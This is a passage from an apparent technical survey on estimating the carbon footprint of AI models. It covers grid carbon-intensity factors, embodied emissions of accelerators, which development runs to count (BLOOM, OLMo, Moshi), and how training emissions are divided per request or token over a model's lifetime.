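The main argument for using average factors in accounting is that customers' reported emissions then add up to what the grid emitted. In the 100 MWh example, applying the average of 160 g per kWh to every customer gives the true total of 16 tonnes. If every customer used the marginal 400 g, their reports would add up to 40 tonnes, two and a half times the true total. Average factors also need less modelling. *LiteCast* (2025), which presents a forecaster for moving computing work to cleaner hours, uses them because Scope 2 reports do.

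Average intensities can mislead someone deciding whether to move a job. If one region has an average of 160 g and another 300 g, but gas plants at 400 g respond to extra demand in both, moving the job from the second region to the first does not reduce emissions, although the averages suggest a cut of nearly half. *Ichnos+* and *A Systematic Evaluation* both treat the marginal factor as better in principle for measuring the effect of shifting demand.

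Critics doubt that marginal carbon intensity works in practice, even for deciding when to run jobs. *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity* (2025) argues that the values can't be observed and come from models outsiders can't verify. It adds that a marginal value of zero doesn't show how much surplus power is available, so ten data centres could all start jobs in response when there is only enough spare wind for one. It would prefer grid operators to report the surplus directly, because they can measure it rather than model it.

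The criticism is convincing for reporting, and for schedulers that follow a marginal signal from minute to minute. It is less convincing for large, slow decisions, where ignoring the marginal effect amounts to assuming that new demand gets the existing mix. These matches seem reasonable:

| Purpose | Suitable factor |
|---|---|
| Reporting a model's share of a grid's emissions | Average, hourly if the log allows |
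| Reporting what a company bought | Market-based, next to the location-based figure |
| Delaying a flexible job by a few hours | Short-run marginal, or data on surplus power |
| Choosing where to build a data centre | Long-run marginal |
| Comparing the efficiency of two models | The same factor for both, or kilowatt-hours alone |

Bashir and colleagues group the choices of carbon intensity by what each requires. Developers can already report a yearly, location-based average. Hourly values require data that developers could collect but mostly don't. Choosing between average and marginal intensity, or between location-based and market-based accounting, requires agreement across the industry.

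### Gas turbines at the data centre

In several places, new data centres would have to wait years for a grid connection, so some developers install gas turbines on site. xAI, for example, used turbines to get its first large data centre in Memphis running. Engineers call such generation "behind the meter" because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter.

The state's average grid carbon intensity doesn't apply to electricity from these turbines. The CLEER dashboard from Sustainable AI Group assumes on-site gas by default, at 640 g per kWh, and lets users enter another value. The default is nearly twice the EPA's figure for Texas, but it is plausible for a simple turbine, which wastes more heat than a large power station. At 35% efficiency, burning the gas produces about 565 g per kWh, and a leak of a little over 1% of the gas would bring the total to 640 g, counting methane's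 warming over 100 years.

The dashboard's default comes with a PUE of 1.45, compared with Google's 1.09. For the same electricity at the server, these two settings together give about 2.5 times the emissions of Google's 2024 location-based factor and about nine times those of its market-based factor. They are a cautious assumption for a company that won't disclose where its power comes from, but a poor one for a data centre on a clean grid.

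Most of the choices in this section are simpler for a data centre known to run entirely on its own turbines. It imports no electricity, and its carbon intensity barely changes with the hour. An extra job makes the same turbines burn more gas, so the average and short-run marginal values are close. If the company owns the turbines, their chimney emissions fall under Scope 1, the GHG Protocol's category for emissions from a company's own sources, and renewable-electricity certificates can't reduce them.

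The remaining uncertainty is mainly in the turbines' efficiency, which the operator can calculate from its gas bill and generation records, and the methane leak, which it usually can't. Sites that combine turbines with a grid connection are harder to assess because the share of electricity from each can change from day to day. Outsiders might not even know the turbines exist unless the company has disclosed them or applied for a public air-pollution permit.

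## Emissions from making the hardware

Chip manufacturers usually report emissions for the whole company, not for each chip. Estimators therefore use a model of the factory to estimate a chip's emissions, add those from making the rest of the server, and assign a share of the total to the machine-learning job.

### From wafer to chip

A factory prints many copies of a chip, called dies, on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Most tools calculate emissions per square centimetre and scale them up to the die. Bhagavathula, Han and Gupta (2024), in *Understanding the Implications of Uncertainty in Embodied Carbon Models for Sustainable Computing*, use the formula from ACT, an open carbon model for hardware:

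```
emissions per cm² = energy per cm² × factory's carbon intensity + process gases + materials
emissions per die = emissions per cm² × die area ÷ yield
```

Chip factories etch patterns into silicon with gases, some of which warm the air thousands of times as much as the same mass of CO2 if they escape. Making a faulty die emits as much as making a good one, and the emissions of both are counted toward the good dies. Emissions per good die therefore rise as yield, the share of dies that work, falls.

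Suppose a factory uses 3 kWh per cm² on a grid that emits 0.5 kg of CO₂e per kWh, and gases and materials add 0.3 kg and 0.5 kg per cm². Each square centimetre then emits 2.3 kg, and an accelerator die of 8 cm² emits 18 kg if every die works. But a large die is more likely to contain a defect. A common formula for yield, the share of dies that work, is e^(−defects per cm² × area). It gives 45% for this die at 0.1 defects per cm², so each working die accounts for 41 kg. Halving the defects would cut that to 27 kg, but for a die of 1 cm² it would save only about 5%. The formula probably overstates the waste for GPUs, because manufacturers can switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

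The factory knows most of the inputs, and outsiders have to piece them together:

| Input | Who knows it | What outsiders have |
|---|---|---|
| Die area | Chip designer, or anyone who opens the package | Published for many chips, but not for NVIDIA's B200 |
| Energy per cm² | Factory | 0.8–3.5 kWh across processes in one dataset, 1.56–3.77 kWh in a newer one |
| Carbon intensity | Grid operator, once the factory's location is public | Good data for each country |
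| Process gases | Factory | Emission factors with errors of up to 300% for one gas |
| Materials | Factory's suppliers | Too little data to give a range |
| Yield | Factory | Defect rates for a few processes |

Both energy datasets trace back to imec, a Belgian semiconductor research institute that simulates a chip factory. For some processes, the emissions per cm² in imec's 2020 and 2023 assessments differ by a factor of up to 1.5. Actual emissions per cm² also change as a factory gains experience. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, improved the energy efficiency of one older process 2.6-fold during that process's first three years of mass production.

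The footprint of a chip depends on where it is made, because chip factories use a lot of electricity and grids differ in carbon intensity. *Architecture Carbon Tool v3* (Lee, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), Meta's update of ACT, recalculates the footprint of a Dell server as if its processors, memory and drives came from the United States instead of Taiwan. The estimate falls 39%, from 1,518 kg to 926 kg. The calculation scales each component's whole footprint by the ratio of the two grids' carbon intensities, but moving a factory wouldn't change the emissions from the gases and materials it uses. If only half of the emissions came from electricity, as Schneider and colleagues report for TSMC as a company, the cut would be about 20%.

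### Memory, packaging and the rest of the server

Modern accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory dies next to the main chip. Estimators usually multiply the memory's capacity by an emissions factor per gigabyte, and these factors differ a lot. NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100*, which covers a board with eight H100 GPUs, implies 0.85 kg per GB. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) uses 1.84 kg per GB. Its factor is based on the average density of memory chips from 2015 to 2021, and newer chips store more data per square centimetre. For the solid-state drives in servers, Bhagavathula and colleagues cite a collection of 94 manufacturer reports with values from under 0.1 to over 0.4 kg per GB.

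Packaging joins the dies into one unit, and a failure at this stage can waste working dies. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (2026) assumes that each die is attached successfully 99% of the time, so 89% of 12-die packages work. At 97%, only 69% would work, and emissions per working package would be 28% higher. The study leaves out the extra work of thinning memory dies before stacking them, for lack of data.

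Making the server that holds the accelerators also produces emissions. Schneider and colleagues cite a review of six published server assessments that range from 423 kg to 15,593 kg, partly because the servers held very different amounts of memory and storage. The rest of the server can account for more emissions than the GPUs. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) counts 1,400 kg for a server with two processors and 656 kg for the four H100s inside it.

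Google spreads the emissions from constructing a data centre over 20 years, which adds between 59 kg and 218 kg per TPU over the chip's life. This is 15–20% of the TPU's embodied emissions but under 5% of its lifetime emissions, which include electricity. Leaving the building out therefore noticeably lowers an estimate of embodied emissions but has little effect on the lifetime total.

### Ranges instead of single figures

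ACT and similar tools return one number per chip. Bhagavathula and colleagues replaced four of the inputs with probability distributions, and the same group at Cornell Tech developed the method further in *CarbonClarity* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025). They kept materials at a fixed value because they had no data on the spread. The four distributions are:

- Energy per cm²: one value for each year since the process entered mass production. A small bell curve around each value turns the scattered points into a smooth distribution.
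- Process gases: a bell curve whose width comes from the IPCC's published errors.
- Yield: TSMC's defect rates over time, put into the yield formula with the die's area.
- Carbon intensity: three years of grid data. If nobody knows where the chip came from, each country counts in proportion to its production, such as 69% Taiwan and 31% South Korea for the 10-nanometre process.

They then combine values from all four, much as a Monte Carlo simulation does, and get a distribution of emissions per cm²:

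| Process | Average | 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm (older) | 1.18 kg | 1.92 kg | 1.6 |
| 7 nm (newer) | 2.52 kg | 4.13 kg | 1.6 |

The true figure should exceed the 95th percentile only one time in twenty. Newer processes are more uncertain in kilograms, as Chen and colleagues emphasise, but the uncertainty in the two rows is almost identical as a proportion of the average. Neither row covers the 5 nm class of process used to make the H100.

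Energy per cm² contributes the most to the spread, and process gases contribute the least. For large dies, low yields add a long tail of high values. The energy distribution mixes early and mature years of production, so a buyer who knew when the factory made the chip could remove much of the spread. But the method treats energy and yield as independent, although both improve as a process matures. A chip from the first year probably had both high energy use and a low yield, so the real tail may be longer than the calculated one.

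The distributions also show how often a single figure would mislead a buyer. Bhagavathula and colleagues compared two laptop GPUs, one from Intel and one from NVIDIA. The Intel chip has lower average embodied emissions, but there is a 27% chance that its emissions are higher than the NVIDIA chip's. This uncertainty matters only if manufacturing dominates the footprint. The NVIDIA chip draws less power, and it was the better choice with over 90% certainty whenever manufacturing carried no more than half the weight in the comparison.

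Chen and colleagues also looked at AMD server processors, which use four small dies instead of one large one. The 95th percentile for the four dies was 29 kg, compared with 51 kg for a single large die, because a defect in a small die spoils less silicon.

### Three kinds of evidence

Assessments of real accelerators start from different evidence. For *More than Carbon*, Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025) took apart an NVIDIA A100. They weighed the components, dissolved the packaging of smaller chips in hot sulphuric acid to measure the dies inside, and ground up samples to analyse the metals. They estimated emissions of 127.6 kg for making one GPU. A teardown gives exact areas and weights but no information about the factory, so they took the emissions per cm² from a commercial database.

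Schneider and colleagues combined Google's internal records for its TPUs, including die areas, yields and gas treatment, with imec's virtual factory. A consultancy commissioned by NVIDIA collected supplier data and filled the gaps with the public version of imec's tool. NVIDIA has published a second footprint, using the same method, for the newer B200. It is 2,274 kg for a board with eight GPUs.

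NVIDIA says its suppliers' data cover over 90% of the board by weight, but they could still miss a large share of the emissions. Most of the weight is presumably metal for cooling, whereas the memory weighs very little and causes 49% of the B200 board's emissions. NVIDIA's list of components with supplier data doesn't mention memory by name.

The published totals also cover different things. Google's figures include flying the hardware to the data centre, for example, and NVIDIA's don't. Counting only manufacture, and leaving out the host server and the building, gives:

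| Accelerator | Memory | Evidence | Emissions per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 40 GB | Teardown | 128 kg |
| A100 | 40 GB | Morand and colleagues' model | 123 kg |
| H100 | 80 GB | NVIDIA's footprint | 164 kg |
| H100 | 80 GB | Morand and colleagues' model, adjusted | 197 kg |
| TPU v5e | 16 GB | Google's records | 187 kg |
| B200 | 180 GB | NVIDIA's footprint | 284 kg |

Morand and colleagues published an estimate of 225 kg for the H100. Their memory figure of 176 kg corresponds to 96 GB, but the GPUs on NVIDIA's board have 80 GB. Correcting the memory size removes almost half of the gap between the two estimates.

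Morand and colleagues' model and the teardown study give totals for the A100 that are within about 20% of each other, but only because large differences between the components cancel. The model assigns about 74 kg of emissions to memory and 16 kg to the main die. The teardown study, as they read it, has a split of roughly 10% memory and 90% main die, or about 10 kg and 95 kg. The totals also aren't independent, since the model takes its memory factor and its value for the rest of the card from an earlier study by one of the teardown's co-authors.

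Google's larger chips are harder to compare. The TPU v5p, with 96 GB of memory, comes to 585 kg including transport. Transport made up about a fifth of the TPU v5e's figure, and if its share is the same for the v5p, about 460 kg remains, 2.8 times NVIDIA's figure for an H100. Google's figure also covers the tray's enclosure and network card, but Google hasn't published the die area, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap is real. An estimator choosing a value for an unfamiliar accelerator should allow for an error of at least a factor of two.

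### Spreading the emissions over a service life

Written out in full, the embodied share in the formula is:

```
job's share = embodied emissions × hours used ÷ (service life in hours × share of time in use)
```

Take the ten-hour job from the worked example, and suppose that the accelerator and its part of the server embody 500 kg:

| Service life | Always in use | In use half the time |
|---|---|---|
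| Three years | 190 g | 381 g |
| Six years | 95 g | 190 g |

Generating the job's electricity emitted 2.8 kg, and making the hardware adds between 3% and 14% to that, depending on two numbers that nobody knows when the job runs. Falk and colleagues divide the manufacturing emissions by the hardware's time in use, which assigns the idle hours' share to the jobs as well. Dividing by calendar time instead leaves that share with the operator. The same choice arises with idle electricity.

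Falk and colleagues assume a hardware life of three years, citing measurements of how long GPUs last in computing clusters. Google assumes six, and the Lucie assessment ten. Ten years isn't necessarily unrealistic, but Falk and colleagues point out that heavy use heats and wears the chips. An operator who keeps every GPU busy may have to replace them sooner, so assuming both a ten-year life and constant use is probably too optimistic.

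Three recent estimates for H100s show how much the assumed life can hide. The third comes from *Green500* (2026), which describes a cluster called Kuma:

| Cluster | Embodied per GPU | Assumed life | Per GPU-hour | Per GPU-hour at six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jean Zay (Lucie 7B) | 514 kg | 10 years | 5.9 g | 9.8 g |
| Texas (Olmo 3) | 456 kg | 4 years | 13 g | 8.7 g |
| Kuma | 1,210 kg | 6 years | 23 g | 23 g |

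The published hourly figures differ by a factor of four. If the same hardware lifetime is assumed for each, the first two are nearly equal and their order reverses. Kuma's figure stays high because it includes the network, storage, administration servers and spare parts. The Jean Zay row covers only the servers and GPUs, and Morrison and colleagues call their figure for the Texas cluster a rough approximation.

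Dividing embodied emissions by computation instead of time can produce much larger errors. NVIDIA reports that embodied emissions fell from 0.66 g per exaFLOP (a billion billion FLOPs) for the H100 to 0.50 g for the B200, even though the newer board's total is 73% higher. Google's figure for the TPU v5p is 58 g per exaFLOP, 88 times the H100's. NVIDIA's figures are consistent with four years of non-stop running at the peak speed reached by skipping multiplications by zero. Google counted the FLOPs its chips actually performed, about 22% of peak, and included the host and the building. NVIDIA's two figures can still be compared with each other because they use the same assumptions, but neither is suitable for estimating a real job's emissions from its FLOPs.

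Reused hardware also raises the question of which owner should count the manufacturing emissions. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) runs language models on discarded V100 GPUs and counts no manufacturing emissions for their second life, on the grounds that the first owner's three years of use already covered them. This is consistent as long as the first owner spread the emissions over three years. If the first owner spread them over eight years because it expected to resell the cards, five-eighths of the emissions would go uncounted.

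Company reports follow the GHG Protocol's corporate standard, which counts all of the hardware's manufacturing emissions in the year of purchase. Schneider and colleagues note that hardware made up about 32% of Google's reported emissions in 2023, compared with about 25% of a TPU's lifetime emissions under market-based accounting. A company that is buying hardware quickly will report a high share from manufacturing, and dividing that year's total among its current jobs would assign them emissions that belong to the chips' future work.

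### Why a clean grid raises the hardware's share

As with Berget AI's Swedish request, hardware makes up more of a training run's total on a clean grid, because its emissions don't depend on where the job runs. The 25 tonnes for BLOOM in the comparison with GPT-3 covered only the electricity of the computation itself. Luccioni and colleagues added 14.6 tonnes for idle equipment and 11.2 tonnes for making the hardware, for a total of 50.5 tonnes. The same job on other grids would look like this:

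| Grid | Carbon intensity | Electricity | Hardware | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 8 g/kWh | 5.5 t | 11.2 t | 67% |
| France (actual) | 57 g/kWh | 39.3 t | 11.2 t | 22% |
| United States, as for GPT-3 | 429 g/kWh | 296 t | 11.2 t | 4% |

Falk and colleagues found the same pattern for the GPU alone, where electricity caused 87% of the emissions for BLOOM in France and 97% for GPT-4 in Iowa. Their abstract gives 96% for BLOOM, which doesn't match their results. Counting clean-energy contracts also raises the hardware's share. Embodied emissions are around 10% of a TPU's lifetime total with location-based electricity accounting and 20–26% with market-based accounting, which includes those contracts. *Expert Assessment* (2025) reports that Mistral AI, a French developer, put the hardware's share for its Large 2 model at 11%.

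The 11.2-tonne estimate for BLOOM's hardware is uncertain. Luccioni and colleagues used 150 kg per GPU, which the original source called arbitrary, though the teardown later gave a similar figure. Halving the assumed service life would double the hardware's emissions to 22.4 tonnes. In France that would raise BLOOM's total by 22%, about as much as a 30% error in the electricity figure. On the American grid it would raise the total by less than 4%, so an estimator there would do better to spend the time improving the electricity figure.

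## Which work is counted, and over how many uses it is divided

The electricity, the carbon intensity and the hardware share give the emissions of one job. Building a model takes hundreds or thousands of jobs, and the output of most of them is never used. An estimator has to decide which jobs to count towards the model's emissions. To calculate emissions per use, the estimator also has to divide the total by the number of uses, which nobody knows until the developer retires the model.

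### The activity boundary

The activity boundary is the part of the system boundary that lists which kinds of work an estimate covers. For a language model, the candidates are:

- the final run, which produces the version that the developer releases
- failed runs, which a bug or a bad setting has spoiled
- experiments, which compare designs, datasets and settings, usually on smaller models
- data processing, which includes collecting and filtering text and, increasingly, generating it with another model
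- evaluation, which tests the model during and after training
- later updates to a model already in use

Developers who publish a carbon figure usually count only the final training run. Bashir and colleagues point out that ISO 14044, the international standard for life cycle assessment, allows estimators to omit only minor processes, typically those below 1% of the energy or mass. Development work is far above that threshold in every project that has published its numbers.

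### BLOOM at 25 tonnes and at 124

BLOOM has the most detailed public accounts, and its total grows fivefold as the boundary widens. Luccioni and colleagues build it up like this:

| What the total covers | Added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in the final run | 433 MWh × 57 g/kWh | 24.7 t |
| Idle power and infrastructure | 14.6 t | 39.3 t |
| Making the hardware | 11.2 t | 50.5 t |
| All the project's other runs | 73.3 t | 123.8 t |

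The second total, 39.3 tonnes, is probably too high. The 433 MWh is 1.08 million GPU-hours multiplied by the A100's rated power of 400 watts, which already includes a chip's idle power, so adding 14.6 tonnes for idle chips counts that power twice. Luccioni and colleagues also measured the whole system at 200 kilowatts during training, which comes to about 568 MWh over the 118-day run, or 32 tonnes.

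The last step seems to contain an error. Researchers used 3.46 million GPU-hours across the project, and the GPUs' electricity emitted 66.3 tonnes. The 73.3 tonnes are described as emissions from idle power and hardware for all of these runs, so they should be added to the 66.3, for a total of 139.6 tonnes. The published total of 123.8 instead adds 73.3 to the 50.5 from the row above, which leaves out 41.6 tonnes from the other runs' GPU electricity and counts 25.8 tonnes from the final run's idle power and hardware twice.

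Many later papers repeat that the final run caused 37% of BLOOM's emissions. But 24.7 is only 20% of 123.8. The 37% comes from dividing 24.7 by 66.3, with GPU electricity alone on both sides. *BLOOM* gave the 37% as a share of "overall emissions" without the denominator, and Bashir and colleagues attach it to the 123.8 tonnes. The share depends on what the two numbers cover:

| Final run | Whole project | Share |
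|---|---|---|
| 1.08 million GPU-hours | 3.46 million GPU-hours | 31% |
| 24.7 t, GPU electricity | 66.3 t, GPU electricity | 37% |
| 50.5 t, with idle power and hardware | 139.6 t, with idle power and hardware | 36% |
| 24.7 t, GPU electricity | 123.8 t, with idle power and hardware | 20% |

Each of the first three rows compares figures that use the same boundary, and the results are close. The share of GPU-hours is a little lower because 2.2 million of the project's hours were on V100s, which draw less power than A100s. The last row mixes two boundaries, so its result isn't meaningful.

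Deciding which other runs to count towards a model's footprint also takes judgement. On the way to BLOOM's final design, the team trained a model with 104 billion parameters (15.2 tonnes) and one with a billion (9.1 tonnes), and it publicly released some of the smaller models. A released model could count as an experiment for BLOOM or as a product with its own footprint. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment* that a developer could assess a whole family of models together. The developer would then not have to divide shared work between the models, but a user who wants the footprint of one model would still need that division.

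### OLMo, Olmo 3 and Moshi

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes the emissions from developing its models as well as the models themselves. For the first OLMo models, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports 312 tonnes for final runs, 159 for development and 22 for hardware, 493 in all. It puts development at about 50% "of that of training", which is 159 divided by 312, but development was about a third of all emissions from running the chips.

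Later papers changed the meaning of the "half" when they repeated it. Bashir and colleagues say the final run was about 50% of OLMo's total. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) says development can account for at least half of the total footprint. Even Morrison and colleagues, in their 2026 study of Olmo 3, describe the earlier result as about half of total compute.

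The 312 tonnes also include about 29 tonnes from six models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting these as development would raise the development total to 188 tonnes, or two-thirds of the emissions from the remaining final runs.

For Olmo 3, the final runs were a much smaller part of a much larger total:

| Activity | Emissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs | 647 t | 15% |
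| Development | 2,757 t | 65% |
| Generating training data | 675 t | 16% |
| Making the hardware | 172 t | 4% |

The main reason is that training now has more stages. An older model needed one large training stage, which researchers tuned. Olmo 3 went through at least six, each with its own round of experiments. One was reinforcement learning, in which software rewards the model for correct answers to practice problems. Development took 68.5% of the GPU-hours in the first and largest stage and over 91% in every stage after the base model was finished.

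The data-generation figure is less certain than the others. The team generated the text on Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee. Each of its chips contains two dies, which the team counted as separate GPUs and assumed drew 200 watts each. The 675-tonne figure also matches what you get by using the overheads and carbon intensity of the team's own cluster in Texas.

*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) uses logs of 3,534 training runs from the French laboratory Kyutai to estimate the footprint of its speech model, Moshi. Building Moshi took about 3 million GPU-hours and emitted 319 tonnes. Designing and tuning the model took 71% of the GPU-hours, failed runs and debugging almost 14%, and the final runs less than 4%. Another 11% went on safety analyses and ablation studies, which remove one part of a design at a time to see whether it mattered.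 Even this broad count leaves out collecting, processing and storing the data.

López-Rauhut and colleagues give several reasons for such a low share. Kyutai was a new laboratory, so all of its early exploration fell within the project, whereas an established laboratory can draw on earlier work that isn't counted toward its new model. Moshi's design was also new. The final run took 15.5% of the GPU-hours for its most conventional part, a text model called Helium, but only 0.9% for the tokenizer, which turns sound into units the model can process.

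An outsider who knows only the final run therefore has little basis for estimating the footprint of development. The multiplier that accounts for development was 1.5 for OLMo, 2.7 for BLOOM, 5.6 for Olmo 3 and over 25 for Moshi. Morrison and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final runs account for 10–23% of research computing budgets at three large AI companies, which suggests a multiplier between 4 and 10. Those budgets also pay for research on unreleased models, so the range is only a rough guide for any particular model.

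### When training ends

Developers keep training a model after its release, for example to make it safer or to refresh its knowledge. Bashir and colleagues say that a developer can add an update's emissions to the original total or treat the updated version as a new model.

Suppose a developer expects 15 billion requests and spreads 1,000 tonnes of training emissions over them, or 0.067 g each. After 10 billion requests, it trains an update that emits 200 tonnes. If the update counts as part of the same model, the remaining 5 billion requests account for the 200 tonnes plus the 333 tonnes left from the original training, or 0.107 g each. If the update counts as a new model, they account for only the 200 tonnes, or 0.04 g each. The developer then has to assign the 333 tonnes to the first 10 billion requests, which raises their share from 0.067 to 0.1 g each.

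Both methods assign all 1,200 tonnes, but their figures for users of the updated version differ by a factor of 2.7. No standard specifies which figure the developer should publish.

### Models that other companies build on

Many companies fine-tune an open model, training it a little further on their own examples. Meta disclosed 1,900 tonnes of emissions from training Llama 3 70B. If a thousand companies build products on it and each reports the full training emissions, their reports add up to 1.9 million tonnes. If each company attributes the emissions to Meta, while Meta attributes them to the model's users, no one reports them.

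ISO 14044 has three procedures for processes that several products share, and Bashir and colleagues argue that none of them works here. Dividing by physical use would require knowing how much each company runs the model, which nobody can observe for an open one. Dividing by revenue would require figures that companies keep private. The third procedure widens the system boundary until there is nothing left to divide, but the products built on one model are too different to treat as substitutes for each other. Bashir and colleagues list three possible conventions instead:

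| Convention | Effect on the total | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original developer reports training | Counts it once | Fine-tuned models look almost free |
| The developer publishes an amount per download or request | Counts it once if the forecast number is right | One download may serve one user or a million |
| Each company declares a fraction | May count too much or too little | Nobody coordinates the fractions |

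The first convention is the easiest to audit, and it suits adding up the whole industry's emissions. It is a poor guide for a buyer comparing two products, because a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model will report far less than one that trained its own. For example, Moshi's text model, Helium, took 14% of the project's computing, or about 45 tonnes if emissions were proportional to computing. Had Kyutai started from another developer's text model, Moshi's footprint would have excluded those tonnes, although someone would still have had to train that model.

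The second convention resembles how manufacturers pass a component's footprint to their customers. The problem is that it divides by future use, so it needs a forecast of downloads or requests.

### Requests, tokens and accelerator-seconds

Fernandez and colleagues write the emissions of one use as a sum of three parts:

```
emissions per use = inference for that use
                  + share of making the hardware
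                  + (experiments + training) ÷ uses over the model's lifetime
```

The formula needs a functional unit, the unit of useful work that counts as a "use". It is usually a request, a token or an accelerator-second (one chip working for one second). The choice doesn't change total emissions, but it changes how much is attributed to each user.

Suppose 1 kg of training emissions is to be divided between two requests. One is a chat question with 500 tokens of input and 500 of output, which occupies a chip for one second. The other is a single step by a coding agent, with 68,000 tokens of input and 250 of output, which occupies a chip for three seconds.

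| Functional unit | Chat question | Coding step |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 500 g | 500 g |
| Output token | 667 g | 333 g |
| Input or output token | 14 g | 986 g |
| Accelerator-second | 250 g | 750 g |

The coding step's share ranges from a third of the emissions to nearly all of them. The step's length is realistic. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites an analysis of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which the median request had 68,000 tokens of context and 247 of output. The servers had already processed about 63,000 of the input tokens and kept the results in memory, so only about 5,000 needed new computation. A method that counts all input tokens equally would therefore assign far too much to the coding step. Counting only the new ones would assign it 840 g of the kilogram and leave 160 g for the other step.

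Requests are the easiest unit to count and forecast, but a one-word answer and a long report each count as one request. Output tokens match how companies already charge for text models, and Bashir and colleagues recommend them for services that handle only text. But the energy used per token varies. Luo and colleagues found that an agent working through tasks one at a time used 63 times as much energy per output token as a fully loaded server.

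A comparison per token, like CLEER's, also leaves out the extra text that a reasoning model writes. When Luo and colleagues switched on a model's extended thinking mode, energy per token changed by less than 1%, but the model wrote 21–75% more tokens per problem. A comparison per solved problem would include the energy used for those extra tokens and also account for any problems that only the thinking mode could solve. *Unveiling Environmental Impacts of Large Language Model Serving* (2025) comes closer to this by counting only tokens that meet set standards of quality and speed.

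Accelerator-seconds track resource use most closely, and they work for images and speech, which have no text to count. But users can't see them, and an old chip does much less work in a second than a new one. An estimator comparing services that run on different hardware would first have to convert between chips.

### Why a median says little about the total

If 90 of 100 prompts use 0.3 Wh each and 10 longer ones use 5 Wh each, the total is 77 Wh. The long prompts account for 50 Wh of that. Multiplying the median, 0.3 Wh, by 100 gives only 30 Wh. If the long prompts used twice as much energy, the total would rise to 127 Wh but the median would stay the same. Multiplying the mean, 0.77 Wh in the original example, by the number of prompts gives the correct total.

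In *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, Garland and Heneghan (2026) modelled the electricity a university would need for chatbots and other AI tools. Their median request used 0.297 Wh, close to the published figures for ChatGPT and Gemini, but the mean was 0.797 Wh, and the top tenth of requests used about 60% of the electricity.

Counting prompts can also give a misleading estimate, because one user message may set off several calls to the model, for instance when an agent searches the web and then revises its answer. Garland and Heneghan calculate that multiplying the median by the number of visible prompts would underestimate current electricity use by a factor of about 3.4. In their scenario for 2030, with much heavier use of agents, the factor is about 15.

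These results come from a simulation with an assumed mix of tasks, but the skew is well supported. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) also warns that long outputs can account for a disproportionate share of demand, and Elsworth and colleagues saw the same skew in Google's own data. They also report that the most energy-intensive prompts varied a lot over time. That makes the median a steadier way to track progress from month to month, though it is not a way to calculate a total.

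A median also combines poorly with amortised training emissions. Total training emissions divided by total requests is a mean, so adding it to the inference emissions of a median prompt produces a figure that is neither a mean nor a median. Using means for both parts would be consistent. A company that wants to describe an ordinary prompt could instead report median inference emissions and state the training share separately.

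### Forecasting a lifetime

Hardware wears out, but a model retires because a better one arrives. Bashir and colleagues list how long several models remained in service:

| Model | Time from release to retirement or successor |
|---|---|
| Claude 2 | about 13 months |
| Llama 2 | about 14 months |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | about 16 months |
| GPT-4 | about 25 months |

A developer can't know at training time when competitors will release their next models or how popular its own will be. Traffic to ChatGPT rose 55% after OpenAI released GPT-4o. If such a rise lasted for a model's whole life, it would cut training emissions per request by about 35%.

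If a model used 45,000 MWh in training, the figure Bashir and colleagues use for a frontier model, and answers 100 million requests a day for 25 months, its training electricity comes to 0.59 Wh per request. If the developer retires it after 13 months, the figure is 1.14 Wh, and estimates that used 0.59 Wh have left nearly half of the training electricity unassigned. Bashir and colleagues recommend starting with a cautious estimate, revising it every quarter or year, and correcting earlier figures when the model retires.

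Dividing a model's emissions over its uses works only if somebody can count the requests. For an open model that thousands of organisations run on their own machines, nobody knows the total. Download counts might give the order of magnitude.

Another approach is to calculate how many requests it would take for inference to emit as much as training. For OLMo 2 7B, the 2025 study by Morrison and colleagues estimated 1.05 billion requests if they arrive one per second, and 20.9 billion if the server always has a full batch. Efficient serving raises the number because each request emits less. This approach doesn't require a forecast of how many requests the model will serve, but it also doesn't determine what share of the training emissions to assign to a user's request.

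Some decisions don't require a forecast of how many times a model will be used. Someone deciding whether to send it a question needs only the inference emissions, because the training emissions have already happened and another question won't add to them. A company deciding whether to train a replacement also needs the replacement's training emissions, because it can still avoid them.

### Can two honest reports differ a hundredfold?

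Bashir and colleagues combine the boundary and the lifetime in one formula, which gives training's share of a model's emissions:

```
f = T ÷ (T + N × c)
```

Training's share of a model's emissions is T/(T + Nc), where T is the training emissions, N the number of requests over the model's life and c the inference emissions per request. For a model with 100 million requests a day, the paper's table puts this share at 63% when T covers only the final training run and 89% when it covers the whole project.

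The lifetime and energy per request behind that row aren't stated, but 25 months and 0.35 Wh reproduce it. Over that lifetime the model answers 76 billion requests, using 26,600 MWh. The final training run uses 45,000 MWh, which is 63% of the combined 71,600 MWh. The wider boundary multiplies training energy by five, to 225,000 MWh, or 89% of the new total. At 2.5 billion requests a day, training's share falls to 6% with the final run alone and 25% with the wider boundary, so training takes a larger share of the energy when a model gets fewer requests.

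Using megawatt-hours in the formula means assuming that training and inference run on equally clean electricity. BLOOM trained in France, while its test service ran in Iowa at 394 g/kWh and emitted about 19 kg a day. Over a year, the service would emit 6.9 tonnes, and training's 50.5 tonnes would be 88% of the total. At the French carbon intensity, the service would emit 1 tonne a year, and training's share would be 98%.

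Bashir and colleagues conclude that two defensible reports of the same model can differ more than a hundredfold in the training emissions they assign to a request. They multiply three factors: about 5 for the system boundary (as for BLOOM), 6 to 25 for the functional unit, and about 2 for how long the model is in service. The product is between 60 and 250.

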